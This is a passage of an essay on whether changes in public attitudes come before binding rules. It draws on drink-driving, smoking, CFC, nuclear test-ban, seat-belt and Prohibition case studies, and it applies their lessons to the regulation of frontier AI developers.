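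Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, one of the things that open policy windows. A focusing event is a sudden, fairly rare harm or near miss that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Campaigners who have been losing can use it to draw in people who had not been following the issue. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil-spill law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

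A disaster alone is often not enough to move lawmakers. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and legislators concentrated on relief. The Exxon Valdez spill moved the public and the legislature at the same time, as garrotting had before the flogging act that Dicey described. A poll taken after the spill therefore could not show that a change in attitudes had produced the Oil Pollution Act.

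Public alarm can also grow far beyond what the evidence justifies. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein began with people's tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a risk, others hear more examples, take it more seriously and start talking about it too. Some join in because they think the others know something, and some because doubting the danger would make them look callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade. Its reputational part resembles the thresholds for speaking out in Kuran's earlier work.

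Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. Alarm about it in the late 1970s helped produce the Superfund law of 1980, which pays for cleaning up toxic sites. They thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak and that the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. They wanted scientific review and cost-benefit analysis to slow such decisions.

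Their argument is a good reason to prepare a rule before a crisis, when there is time to test it. It is less useful for judging whether a particular alarm is justified, since accurate warnings spread in the same way. When public attention is brief, a legislature that waits for a careful review also risks finding that voters have lost interest.

### How support fades

The economist Anthony Downs described this loss of interest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) and called it the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes its place.

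Downs thought an issue was most likely to follow this path when only a minority suffered from the problem, when the arrangements that caused it benefited many people or a powerful few, and when it was not exciting enough to hold attention. He expected concern about the environment to last longer than most, partly because people could see pollution and blame it on a few companies. He also noticed that agencies and programmes set up during the period of enthusiasm usually survive it. A law passed at the peak may therefore last for decades, but its enforcement will depend on officials working with much less public attention.

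Demand for regulation can also fall because the public has got what it wanted. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 study of American attitudes to government spending. In his model,

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they think they have, and R is their demand for more. Suppose the public wants regulation at 7 on a scale of 10 and has 3, so R is 4. A new law that raises regulation to 6 reduces R to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation is right. If the law goes to 8, R becomes −1 and people start to ask for less.

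Wlezien found clear evidence of this pattern for defence spending, where changes are large and well publicised. The pattern should be weaker for technical regulation that few people notice. A fall in the number of people who want "more regulation" could therefore mean either that they are satisfied or that their attitudes have changed. A voluntary agreement could also lower demand for a statute if voters believe it already binds the companies.

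### When to expect a binding rule

The six conditions below draw on this research, though no single study has tested them together and the exact cut-offs are matters of judgement. They cover only whether a rule is adopted. A case counts against the list if all six conditions held and no binding rule followed within four years, the period Gilens and Page allowed. If rules regularly pass without the first condition, attitudes do not have to change first. A fair test has to include failed proposals as well as famous laws.

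1. **Lasting support.** A majority favoured the rule in at least two surveys with the same wording, a year or more apart, and still favoured it when told its main cost. Support reached this level before any focusing event.
2. **Salience.** Before the vote, many people named the issue among their main concerns, or legislators had gained or lost seats over it.
3. **An agreed rule.** Most supporters in the legislature had settled on one draft and preferred it to having no rule.
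4. **An organised side.** A legislator or campaign group worked on the bill over several years, or the companies that would bear the cost were divided or had stopped resisting.
5. **A path through the veto points.** The bill's supporters controlled each place where it could be stopped, or could offer something to whoever did.
6. **An opening used in time.** An event, an election or a legal deadline put the issue on the agenda, and the legislature voted before public attention returned to its earlier level.

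## For which regulated risks did attitudes change before the law?

In 1960, people in most rich countries could smoke almost anywhere and drive home after several drinks with little to fear from the police. Their spray cans often contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which nobody yet suspected of damaging the ozone layer, and several governments had exploded nuclear weapons in the open air. By 1990, the public had largely turned against all of these activities, and binding rules restricted them. Attitudes changed before the restrictions on smoking and the American ban on CFC spray cans, but after Britain's modern drink-driving law. The treaty against nuclear tests followed years of protest, but it also suited the governments that signed it.

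### Drink-driving

Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Police could demand a breath test from drivers who had an accident, committed a moving traffic offence or gave them reason to suspect drinking. Doctors pressed hardest for the law. The British Medical Association was frustrated that juries acquitted drivers who had drunk heavily, and it persuaded the transport minister, Barbara Castle, to support the change.

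The sociologist Ross (1981), in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, describes widespread hostility to the proposal, which forced the government to give up a plan for random tests. After the Act took effect in October 1967, the police used their new power so sparingly that the government had to throw away hundreds of thousands of expired test kits. Judges acquitted drivers on technicalities. One court decided that a man whom the police had chased to his home was no longer a driver and so did not have to take a test.

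The Act still had a large effect at first. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967, but they hardly changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. Mileage and alcohol sales did not change. In surveys, the share of pub customers who said they drove home fell from 49% to 37%. Fear of a harsher punishment cannot explain these falls, because the main penalty, losing the driving licence for a year, dated from 1962.

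Bennett and Westwick write in *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967* that some people at the time credited the government's advertising for part of the drop. But that explanation is hard to separate from deterrence, since drivers who see advertisements about a new breath test also learn that they might be caught.

The effect did not last. Ross used tests on drivers who died in crashes to follow what happened.

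| Year | Dead drivers over the legal limit |
|---|---|
| 1967 (to September) | 32% |
| 1968 | 20% |
| 1970 | 23% |
| 1972 | 30% |
| 1974 | 36% |
| 1976 | 38% |

Ross thought drivers had gradually learned how unlikely they were to be caught. In 1970, the police carried out about one breath test for every two million miles driven. A driver who went five miles home from the pub once a week would cover 260 miles a year on those trips, and at that rate could expect a test about once in 7,700 years. The police tested suspicious drivers more often, but even at 50 times the average rate, this driver could expect a test only about once in 150 years.

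A local campaign supports this explanation. In September 1975, the chief constable of Cheshire ordered his officers to test every driver involved in a crash or traffic offence at night. Testing rose to six times the national average, the press reported the resulting row, and serious crashes fell. They had not fallen in July, when he tried the same thing for a week without publicity.

The Act may have done more lasting good than the table suggests. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Forty years of the breathalyser* (2007) puts deaths and serious injuries involving drinking drivers at about 13,000 a year before the Act and 10,000 a decade later. The share of drivers killed who were over the limit could rise while these casualties fell, because sober driving was also becoming safer.

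Britain's much larger improvement came later, after decades of campaigns to make drink-driving seem antisocial. Global Highways' *Breath test 50th anniversary* (2017) reports that deaths attributed to alcohol fell from 1,640 in 1967 to about an eighth of that 50 years later. Total road deaths fell to about a quarter of their 1967 level over the same period, so safer cars and roads probably account for much, but not all, of the improvement.

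The best-known US campaign to change attitudes toward drunk driving began in 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) after a man with previous drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. Victims' families described their losses in public and made drunk driving look like a violent crime instead of bad luck. MADD also lobbied for tougher laws, including the 1984 federal act that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21. Deaths in crashes with a driver over today's usual blood alcohol limit of 0.08% fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to under 18,000 in 1990.

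Because attitudes and laws changed together, the death figures cannot show which mattered more. Survey researchers in Oklahoma City tried to separate the two by asking people about three possible consequences of breaking a law. *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice* (1990) added shame and embarrassment to the legal punishment already in the deterrence model. Shame is the guilt that a person's own attitude makes her feel even if nobody finds out, and embarrassment is a social sanction, the loss of respect from people who matter to her.

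Grasmick, Bursik and Arneklev (1993), in *Reduction in Drunk Driving as a Response to Increased Threats of Shame*, compared answers to identical surveys from 1982 and 1990. The share of people who had driven drunk in the past five years and expected to do so again fell substantially. Despite nearly a decade of new laws, people surveyed in 1990 thought legal punishment no more certain than those surveyed in 1982 had. But they expected to feel shame more often and more strongly, and they thought embarrassment more likely, though no more severe. Grasmick and his colleagues concluded that shame was the main reason for the fall in drunk driving.

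This is some of the best evidence that attitudes can improve compliance when penalties do not. It is weaker evidence about social norms, because how people expected to feel mattered more than how they expected others to react. The surveys also relied on self-reported offences, and people who have come to see drunk driving as shameful may be less willing to admit to it. New laws might have increased the shame by signalling that drunk driving was serious, even if they did not make punishment seem more likely.

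The same research group found a similar change in attitudes to littering after a campaign that appealed to conscience. In *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law*, Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey (1991) report that the share of Oklahoma City residents who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty about littering rose from 37% in 1982 to 67% in 1989. The share who said they would probably litter fell less, from 39% to 31%. Since guilt rose for both offences in the same city, people there may just have become more willing to tell an interviewer that they would feel guilty.

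Deterrence need not fade if the threat is real, as Australia's experience shows. New South Wales introduced random breath testing in December 1982, and police carried out about a million tests in the first year, about one for every three licensed drivers. Road deaths in the state fell from about 1,250 in 1982 to under 1,000 in 1983 and stayed below 1,100 for the rest of the decade. A recession also reduced driving in 1983, but deaths did not return to their old level when the economy recovered. The criminologist Homel found that the tests also gave drinkers an excuse to refuse another round without losing face among friends, so heavy enforcement can weaken a norm that encourages the offence.

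Attitudes to drink-driving in Britain do not seem to have changed before the main law, which saved lives from its first month even though many people resented it. Attitudes mattered more for compliance over the following decades, though New South Wales achieved a lasting fall mainly through enforcement.

### Smoking

About a dozen American states banned cigarette sales early in the twentieth century, long before the modern campaign against smoking. Most were in the Midwest, where few people smoked cigarettes and many thought them immoral. Enforcement was controversial, and all the bans had been repealed by 1927. *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* (1986), a chapter of that year's Surgeon General's report, attributes the final repeals partly to the reaction against Prohibition.

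The modern decline in smoking started with information about health. In January 1964, the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading health official, published a report that linked smoking to lung cancer. According to *Tobacco Control Strategies* (Rabin, 2008), the share of American adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to just under 21% in 2005.

The first studies to link tobacco smoke with ill health in non-smokers appeared only in the 1970s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 3* (1993). Until then, non-smokers could complain of little more than nuisance, and it was hard to say why their comfort should count for more than a smoker's pleasure. Non-smokers' rights groups began to make health arguments in the mid-1970s, about ten years before they had strong data. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes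 cancer, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached the same conclusion in 1993.

Polls show that attitudes to smoking in public changed before most of the laws, and even before scientists had established the danger to non-smokers. In 1964, most non-smokers told government surveyors that being near a smoker was annoying and that fewer places should allow smoking. Most adults agreed with both statements by 1970, and by 1975 most smokers also accepted further restrictions. Minnesota passed the first comprehensive clean-air law that year. The share of Americans living in a state with any restriction on smoking in public places rose from 8% in 1971 to 80% by 1986.

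These surveys come close to the evidence we need, because they repeated the same questions for eleven years and attitudes began to change well before comprehensive laws passed. But the first survey took place after the 1964 report, so we can't tell how much attitudes had already changed. The decline in smoking may also have helped the laws pass, since people who had quit were less likely to oppose them.

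The change in attitudes toward smoking did not immediately produce a norm against it. In three national polls between 1974 and 1978, fewer than 10% of non-smokers said they would ask someone smoking indoors to stop. Yet in a 1973 Minnesota poll, 90% of smokers said they would not be offended if someone asked. Non-smokers may have been reluctant to ask because they overestimated how much smokers would resent it, which would be an example of pluralistic ignorance.

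Smoking laws may have helped correct people's tendency to underestimate their neighbours' support for them. A 1982 study compared northern Californian cities with and without local smoking laws. Support for such laws was similar in both, but residents of cities that had one thought more of their neighbours supported such laws. A single survey can't show whether the laws caused that difference.

Campaigners found it easier to win locally. San Francisco voters approved workplace smoking restrictions in 1983 although the tobacco industry spent heavily against them. Rabin argues that small, close-knit groups could put strong pressure on city and state governments. By 2006, 342 municipalities and 18 states had banned smoking in restaurants. States that produced tobacco passed fewer and weaker laws, which could reflect their residents' attitudes, the industry's power or both.

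People mostly obeyed the early restrictions with very little enforcement. In the first year of San Francisco's workplace law, officials handled 124 complaints, issued one citation and hired nobody. Robert Kagan and Jerome Skolnick (1993) described this as compliance without enforcement. They thought that a no-smoking rule gave non-smokers the confidence to object, and that most smokers already accepted that such objections were reasonable. Compliance did not require extreme disgust. *Banning Smoking in Parks and on Beaches* quotes their observation that people did not yet think of smoking as they thought of spitting.

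Jacobson and Wasserman (1999), in *The Implementation and Enforcement of Tobacco Control Laws*, studied seven states and nineteen localities and similarly found that government agencies rarely enforced clean-air laws, but compliance was generally high because norms had changed. In contrast, officials often had to check on shops to enforce laws against selling cigarettes to teenagers, probably because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to complain.

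A low number of complaints does not always mean that people are complying. Six years after Minnesota's law took effect, only 46% of large businesses had a smoking policy. California extended its workplace ban to bars in 1998, and inspectors in Los Angeles County found that customers complied in only 46% of bars that were not part of a restaurant or hotel. By 2002 the figure had risen to 76%. Interviews in *Implementation of a workplace smoking ban in bars* (Montini and Bero, 2008) suggest that compliance suffered where penalties were minimal or enforcement came late. In Ohio, whose ban began in 2007, officials issued more than 21,000 citations to 4,422 restaurants and bars by the end of 2009, according to the Cato Institute. That is an average of nearly five each, so many owners must have kept breaking the law after a first citation.

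California tried to change attitudes before it banned smoking in bars. Its tobacco programme ran advertisements in which bar workers talked about their health, and sent staff to speak to bar owners. Researchers at UC San Diego reported in 2026 on surveys that asked 1.5 million Americans between 1992 and 2022 where smoking should be allowed. Support for restrictions rose steadily, and states with more support had fewer smokers. This fits the theory that norms reduce smoking, but non-smokers favour restrictions more than smokers do, so falling smoking rates would raise support by themselves.

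A law can also change attitudes, as happened in Ireland after it banned smoking in nearly all workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers before and after the ban, with British smokers as a comparison group. The share of Irish smokers who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. The share who had seen people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98% to 5%. Among smokers at an American hospital, support for its ban similarly rose from 35% to 67% within a year.

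Crooked Timber's *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009) argues that Ireland's smoking ban must have created a new norm because the state could never have policed every pub. The post describes its evidence as anecdotal, and a reader replied that the Dutch ban had met with civil disobedience and that the government was likely to exempt bars without employees. Ireland may have differed because non-smokers there already wanted the ban and smokers had misjudged how much they would dislike it.

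Higher cigarette taxes are the main rival explanation for the long fall in smoking, and Rabin counts them among its principal causes, along with health information and clean-air rules. But taxes do not explain why people stopped smoking in offices and restaurants in particular. The economist Kenneth Warner studied the period up to 1978 and concluded that attitudes had both reduced smoking and produced the laws.

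Rules for the few companies that made cigarettes took far longer than rules for smokers. Congress required a health warning on packets in 1965 and later banned broadcast advertising, but by then the industry supported the ban because stations had to run anti-smoking messages alongside the advertisements. Congress did not give a federal agency general authority over tobacco products until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and long after most Americans had accepted that smoking kills.

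### Ozone-depleting chemicals

CFCs are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use.

American shoppers began to avoid spray cans within months of the first news reports. There is no good series of polls, but sales are arguably a better measure of attitudes because people had to change what they bought. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts the fall in demand at more than half, while Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the later treaty, puts it at nearly two-thirds in *Ozone Diplomacy*. In June 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its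 sprays, and Oregon passed the first state ban. Federal agencies proposed a national ban in late 1976, completed the rules in March 1978 and ended nearly all use of CFCs in spray cans by the end of that year.

Shoppers and companies therefore changed their behavior before any federal penalty existed, and many shoppers did so before a federal ban had been proposed. The later rule did not apply to shoppers. Companies may have expected regulation, but their customers had already given them a reason to drop CFCs.

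Shoppers also had cheap, easy alternatives, such as roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases, which cost less than CFCs but catch fire more easily. It is hard to say how many people would have given up something they valued more. Hardly anyone got rid of a refrigerator, and CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. By the mid-1980s, that growth had offset most of the worldwide fall in CFC production since 1974.

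Differences between countries are some evidence that attitudes mattered. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway, where public concern was relatively strong, banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. The European Community, where the issue attracted less attention, agreed in 1980 only to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% and cap production capacity. But large chemical companies in Britain and France exported CFCs and opposed tighter rules, so the European decision may reflect their influence more than public opinion.

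The companies' interests matter more in explaining the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Only five American companies made CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, had resisted further controls since the aerosol ban. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made regulation look more likely. In September 1986, the industry's lobby group said it would accept an international limit, and DuPont soon supported one too. American producers had already lost the spray-can market and wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. DuPont also thought it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

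The protocol was a good deal for the United States, regardless of public attitudes. Sunstein cites an EPA estimate that it would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. The negotiators also built in a tipping point by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as more countries joined.

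Attitudes still indirectly affected the treaty. The consumer reaction helped bring about the American ban, which gave American companies a reason to want rules for everyone. Each stage depended on an affordable substitute.

### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons over the next year and a half, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

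Protest later spread to the countries that had the bomb. In the spring of 1957, 63% of Americans told Gallup that the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs if all other countries did. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed that year, and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed in 1958. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. In St. Louis, parents sent in their children's baby teeth so that researchers could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that collects in bones and teeth.

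The three governments then testing weapons stopped in late 1958 and began to negotiate. Their pause was voluntary and lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed. Despite eight years of protest, the two countries exploded about a hundred weapons in the atmosphere in 1962.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. None of the three has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980.

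The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). Besides the dates, he cites government records showing that President Eisenhower and his advisers worried about world opinion when they decided to stop testing in 1958. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-founded SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before the final negotiations. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited SANE, Pauling and the group Women Strike for Peace with moving the president towards a treaty.

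Strategic motives better explain when the governments signed and what they agreed to. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy hoped a test ban would make it harder for China and other countries to develop weapons. The two superpowers had already learned a great deal from atmospheric tests and could continue underground, where they later tested hundreds more weapons. Negotiations for a complete ban had failed because the Americans wanted inspectors to check suspicious tremors and the Soviets would accept only a few visits. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors because each country could detect the other's explosions from far away.

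Public demand and the governments' interests probably overlapped on fallout. Most of the protest was about radiation in the air and in milk, which governments could end without giving up their weapons. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959, so the proposal already existed when relations improved. Without the protests, the two governments would have had much less reason to single out atmospheric tests. But the protests cannot explain why they signed in 1963 rather than in 1958 or 1961. It is also harder to argue that public attitudes drove the Soviet decision, because citizens there could not organise against testing. Pressure there came from insiders such as the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and urged officials in 1962 to return to the partial ban.

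The Castle Bravo test shocked officials as well as the public, so the nine years of protest between the test and the treaty do not show that public opinion caused the agreement.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Whom the rule bound | How attitudes changed | Main rule | Did attitudes change first? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving | Millions of individuals | Hostility to the British law in 1967; more shame in Oklahoma City between 1982 and 1990 | Road Safety Act 1967; many US state laws in the 1980s | No in Britain; together in the United States | Publicity and enforcement; safer cars and roads |
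| Smoking in public | Millions of individuals, and the businesses they visited | Majority of US adults for restrictions by 1970 | Minnesota's law of 1975, then hundreds of local and state laws | Yes in the United States; Irish smokers changed their minds after the ban | Cigarette taxes; fewer smokers to object |
| CFCs | A few manufacturers, and states under the treaty | US spray-can sales fell by half or more after 1974 | US ban of 1978; Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Yes for the ban; only indirectly for the treaty | Cheap substitutes; companies' interest in equal rules abroad |
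| Atmospheric nuclear tests | A few states | Protests from 1954; 63% of Americans for a mutual halt in 1957 | Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 | Yes, but a common shock moved the public and officials | Détente after Cuba; underground testing still allowed |

The CFC and test-ban cases most resemble frontier AI, because each rule bound a small number of powerful organisations whose conduct could harm people worldwide. The American CFC ban is the closest precedent for regulating companies, and the test ban is the closest for an agreement between rival states. The smoking and drink-driving cases are more useful for thinking about the thousands of engineers at AI companies, who can shame or encourage one another much as smokers and drinkers did.

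Frontier AI is a harder case than CFCs in two ways. DuPont could give up CFCs, which brought in 2% of its sales, but advanced models are nearly the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying a roll-on deodorant removed one source of CFCs, but switching from one AI developer to another may do nothing to reduce the danger. Demand for safer models could have a similar effect only if customers could tell which models were safer and developers could supply them without falling far behind.

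For an agreement between states to work, violations would need to be about as easy to detect as they were under the test ban. Governments can see a large data centre from space, but not what kind of model a company is training inside it. The test ban also left each side free to continue the part of the competition it valued most. A rule that stopped developers from building more capable models would restrict competition much more than the 1963 treaty did, and would be closer to the complete test ban that the same governments could not agree on.

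## Where did rules or restraint not depend on a prior change in attitudes?

In 1984, about 14% of American drivers wore a seat belt, and most adults opposed a law requiring it. States passed such laws anyway, and within three years the share wearing one had tripled. Campaigners for Prohibition, by contrast, spent decades changing minds before it became law, and it still failed. The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is harder to classify, because fear of retaliation might explain it even without a norm against using them.

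### Seat belts

New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but nobody had to wear them, and years of advertising did little to increase their use. For 1974 models, the federal government required a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974. In a 1977 Gallup poll, 78% opposed a $25 fine for not wearing a belt. In July 1984, 65% still opposed compulsory use.

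New York's law requiring seat belt use, the first in any state, took effect in December 1984, and 31 states had passed similar laws by 1987. Observers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted belted drivers in 19 cities over the same period.

| Year | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 11% |
| 1984 | 14% |
| 1985 | 21% |
| 1986 | 37% |
| 1987 | 42% |

In July 1984, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered car makers to phase in airbags or self-fastening seat belts. She would drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The car makers wanted to avoid the expense, so they paid for a campaign for these laws in the state capitals. This was close to what Wilson calls client politics, because a few companies gained and millions of drivers were mildly inconvenienced, although the drivers also became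 more likely to survive a crash.

Dozens of states therefore adopted a binding rule without meeting the first of the six conditions for adoption listed earlier, lasting majority support. But voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their seat belt laws in November 1986, and neither state had one again until the 1990s.

A 2001 review by Tho Bella Dinh-Zarr and colleagues in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine* found that seat-belt laws typically raised belt use by 33 percentage points. The size of the effect depended on police powers. Some states let police stop a driver just for being unbelted (primary enforcement). Others let them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason (secondary enforcement). Drivers have the same duty under both, but the chance of punishment, Becker's p, is much lower under secondary enforcement.

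NHTSA found in 2004 that 84% of people wore seat belts in states with primary enforcement and 73% did in other states. Attitudes could explain part of that gap, since the stricter law is easier to pass where residents like belts. California is a better test because it switched from secondary to primary enforcement in 1993. Observed belt use in six communities there rose from 58% before the switch to 76% after it. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues put the typical advantage of primary enforcement at about 14 percentage points.

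Publicity mattered too. In autumn 1985, police in Elmira, New York, enforced the seat belt law heavily for three weeks and publicized the campaign widely. Belt use rose from 49% to 77%, then fell to 66% over the next few months, much as the effect of Britain's breath test had faded. A second campaign raised it to 80%.

Public support for seat-belt laws grew later. In NHTSA's 2003 national survey, nearly nine in ten people favoured laws requiring belts in the front seats, and by 2023 about 92% of front-seat occupants wore them. Fear of a fine cannot fully explain this, because New Hampshire has never required adults to wear belts and roughly seven in ten people there still wear them. If the state started near the national average of 14%, use has risen by more than 50 points without an adult law, compared with 78 points nationally. The difference between those figures is a poor measure of the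 laws' effect, because people in New Hampshire also drive in neighbouring states, own cars that chime until they buckle up, and grew up under a state law that covers children.

Seat belts were an easy case for passing a law before attitudes changed. Fastening one takes two seconds and protects the wearer, so after a month of wearing a belt, a person has little left to object to. An AI developer that delays a release for safety tests faces the delay again with every new model, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so compliance alone is less likely to end its objections.

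### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor in the United States from January 1920. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so opponents can block it at more points than an ordinary law. Forty-six of the 48 states eventually ratified this one.

The movement for prohibition was well organised for its size. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, asked its followers to support whichever candidate would vote for prohibition, regardless of his other views or his own drinking. If two candidates each have 45% of the vote and the other 10% of voters care only about alcohol, both have a strong reason to promise a ban, even if most voters would rather not have one. The First World War also helped the movement by turning people against German-American brewers, and the new income tax had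 made the government less dependent on liquor duties.

In Ohio, where the League began, the state legislature ratified the amendment in January 1919. Voters rejected ratification in a November referendum by 479 votes out of about a million, but the Supreme Court ruled that the legislature's decision stood.

The law was also stricter than many of its supporters had expected. The Volstead Act, which put the amendment into effect, counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. That included beer and wine, and some people who had wanted to close the saloons did not want to give up beer.

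At first, about 1,500 federal agents enforced Prohibition in a country of more than 100 million people. Congress expected the states to do much of the enforcement, but Maryland never passed an enforcement law and New York repealed its own in 1923. Buying and drinking alcohol remained legal, so customers risked no punishment and had no reason to report sellers. Acemoglu and Jackson's model predicts that under these conditions people will stop reporting violations of a strict law. In 1929, Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence from six months to five years and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000. The states ratified repeal in December 1933.

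Nobody knows exactly how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because illegal sellers did not report their sales. Miron and Zwiebel (1991) estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They concluded that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60% or 70% within several years. But cirrhosis deaths had begun to fall well before 1920, and Dills and Miron (2004) attributed only a 10% to 20% reduction in cirrhosis to Prohibition. The ban probably did reduce drinking, though by less than its supporters had hoped, which suggests that some people complied despite its eventual repeal.

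Opinion polls from the Prohibition era are poor. In 1922, the *Literary Digest* magazine mailed out ballots, and about 39% of those who replied wanted strict enforcement, 41% wanted to allow beer and light wine, and 21% wanted repeal. The share for repeal rose to 40% in 1930 and over 70% in 1932. The same method led the magazine to predict the wrong winner of the 1936 presidential election, but its 1932 result is close to the actual vote in the state elections of 1933, when nearly three-quarters of voters chose delegates who favoured repeal. We can't tell how much of the change came from the failures of enforcement and how much from the Depression, which made the jobs and tax revenue from a legal liquor trade very attractive.

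Prohibition counts against the idea that a long campaign to change attitudes is enough. In many rural Protestant communities, drinkers could expect their neighbours to think less of them. This social norm was much weaker in the big cities, where many of the people subject to the law lived. Sumner had warned about this difference in the case of liquor laws. The League's success in the legislatures hid it, because a legislator's vote reflects what he expects the voters who can unseat him to do and is weak evidence that the whole population accepts the rule.

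### Fear of retaliation or a nuclear taboo?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although states have built about 125,000 of them. The usual explanation is deterrence, since a country that launches a nuclear attack on a nuclear power can expect one in return. Deterrence explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991, when its enemies had none. It is also hard to explain through deterrence why Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which could have destroyed Buenos Aires.

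In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Tannenwald (1999) called the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". She argued that using nuclear weapons had become taboo, meaning that the norm against it was so strong that people hardly considered breaking it, even when doing so would benefit them. She accepted in an interview with SGI Quarterly that deterrence mattered, but thought the taboo was needed to explain restraint where nobody could retaliate.

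Tannenwald's best evidence comes from officials who resented the norm against using nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council in February 1953 that "we should break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, according to a record quoted in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*. In October, he said the government must somehow remove the taboo. Dulles had no reason to exaggerate an obstacle he wanted to get rid of. In Bicchieri's terms, he did not share the attitude but recognised that other people expected the United States to hold back. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) gives a similar description of Tannenwald's account of Korea, in which many in the administration thought atomic weapons could halt the Chinese offensive, but Eisenhower worried about reactions at home and abroad.

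But officials also had practical reasons for restraint. China's ally, the Soviet Union, had tested a bomb in 1949 and might have retaliated on its behalf. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would do little against troops scattered in Vietnam's jungles and might encourage the other side to obtain some. Colin Powell, the senior American officer during the Gulf War, recalled that his staff had studied nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces and found that an attack on even one division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, Tannenwald (2003) herself weighs military and political reasons alongside normative ones, and the records rarely allow anyone to separate them fully.

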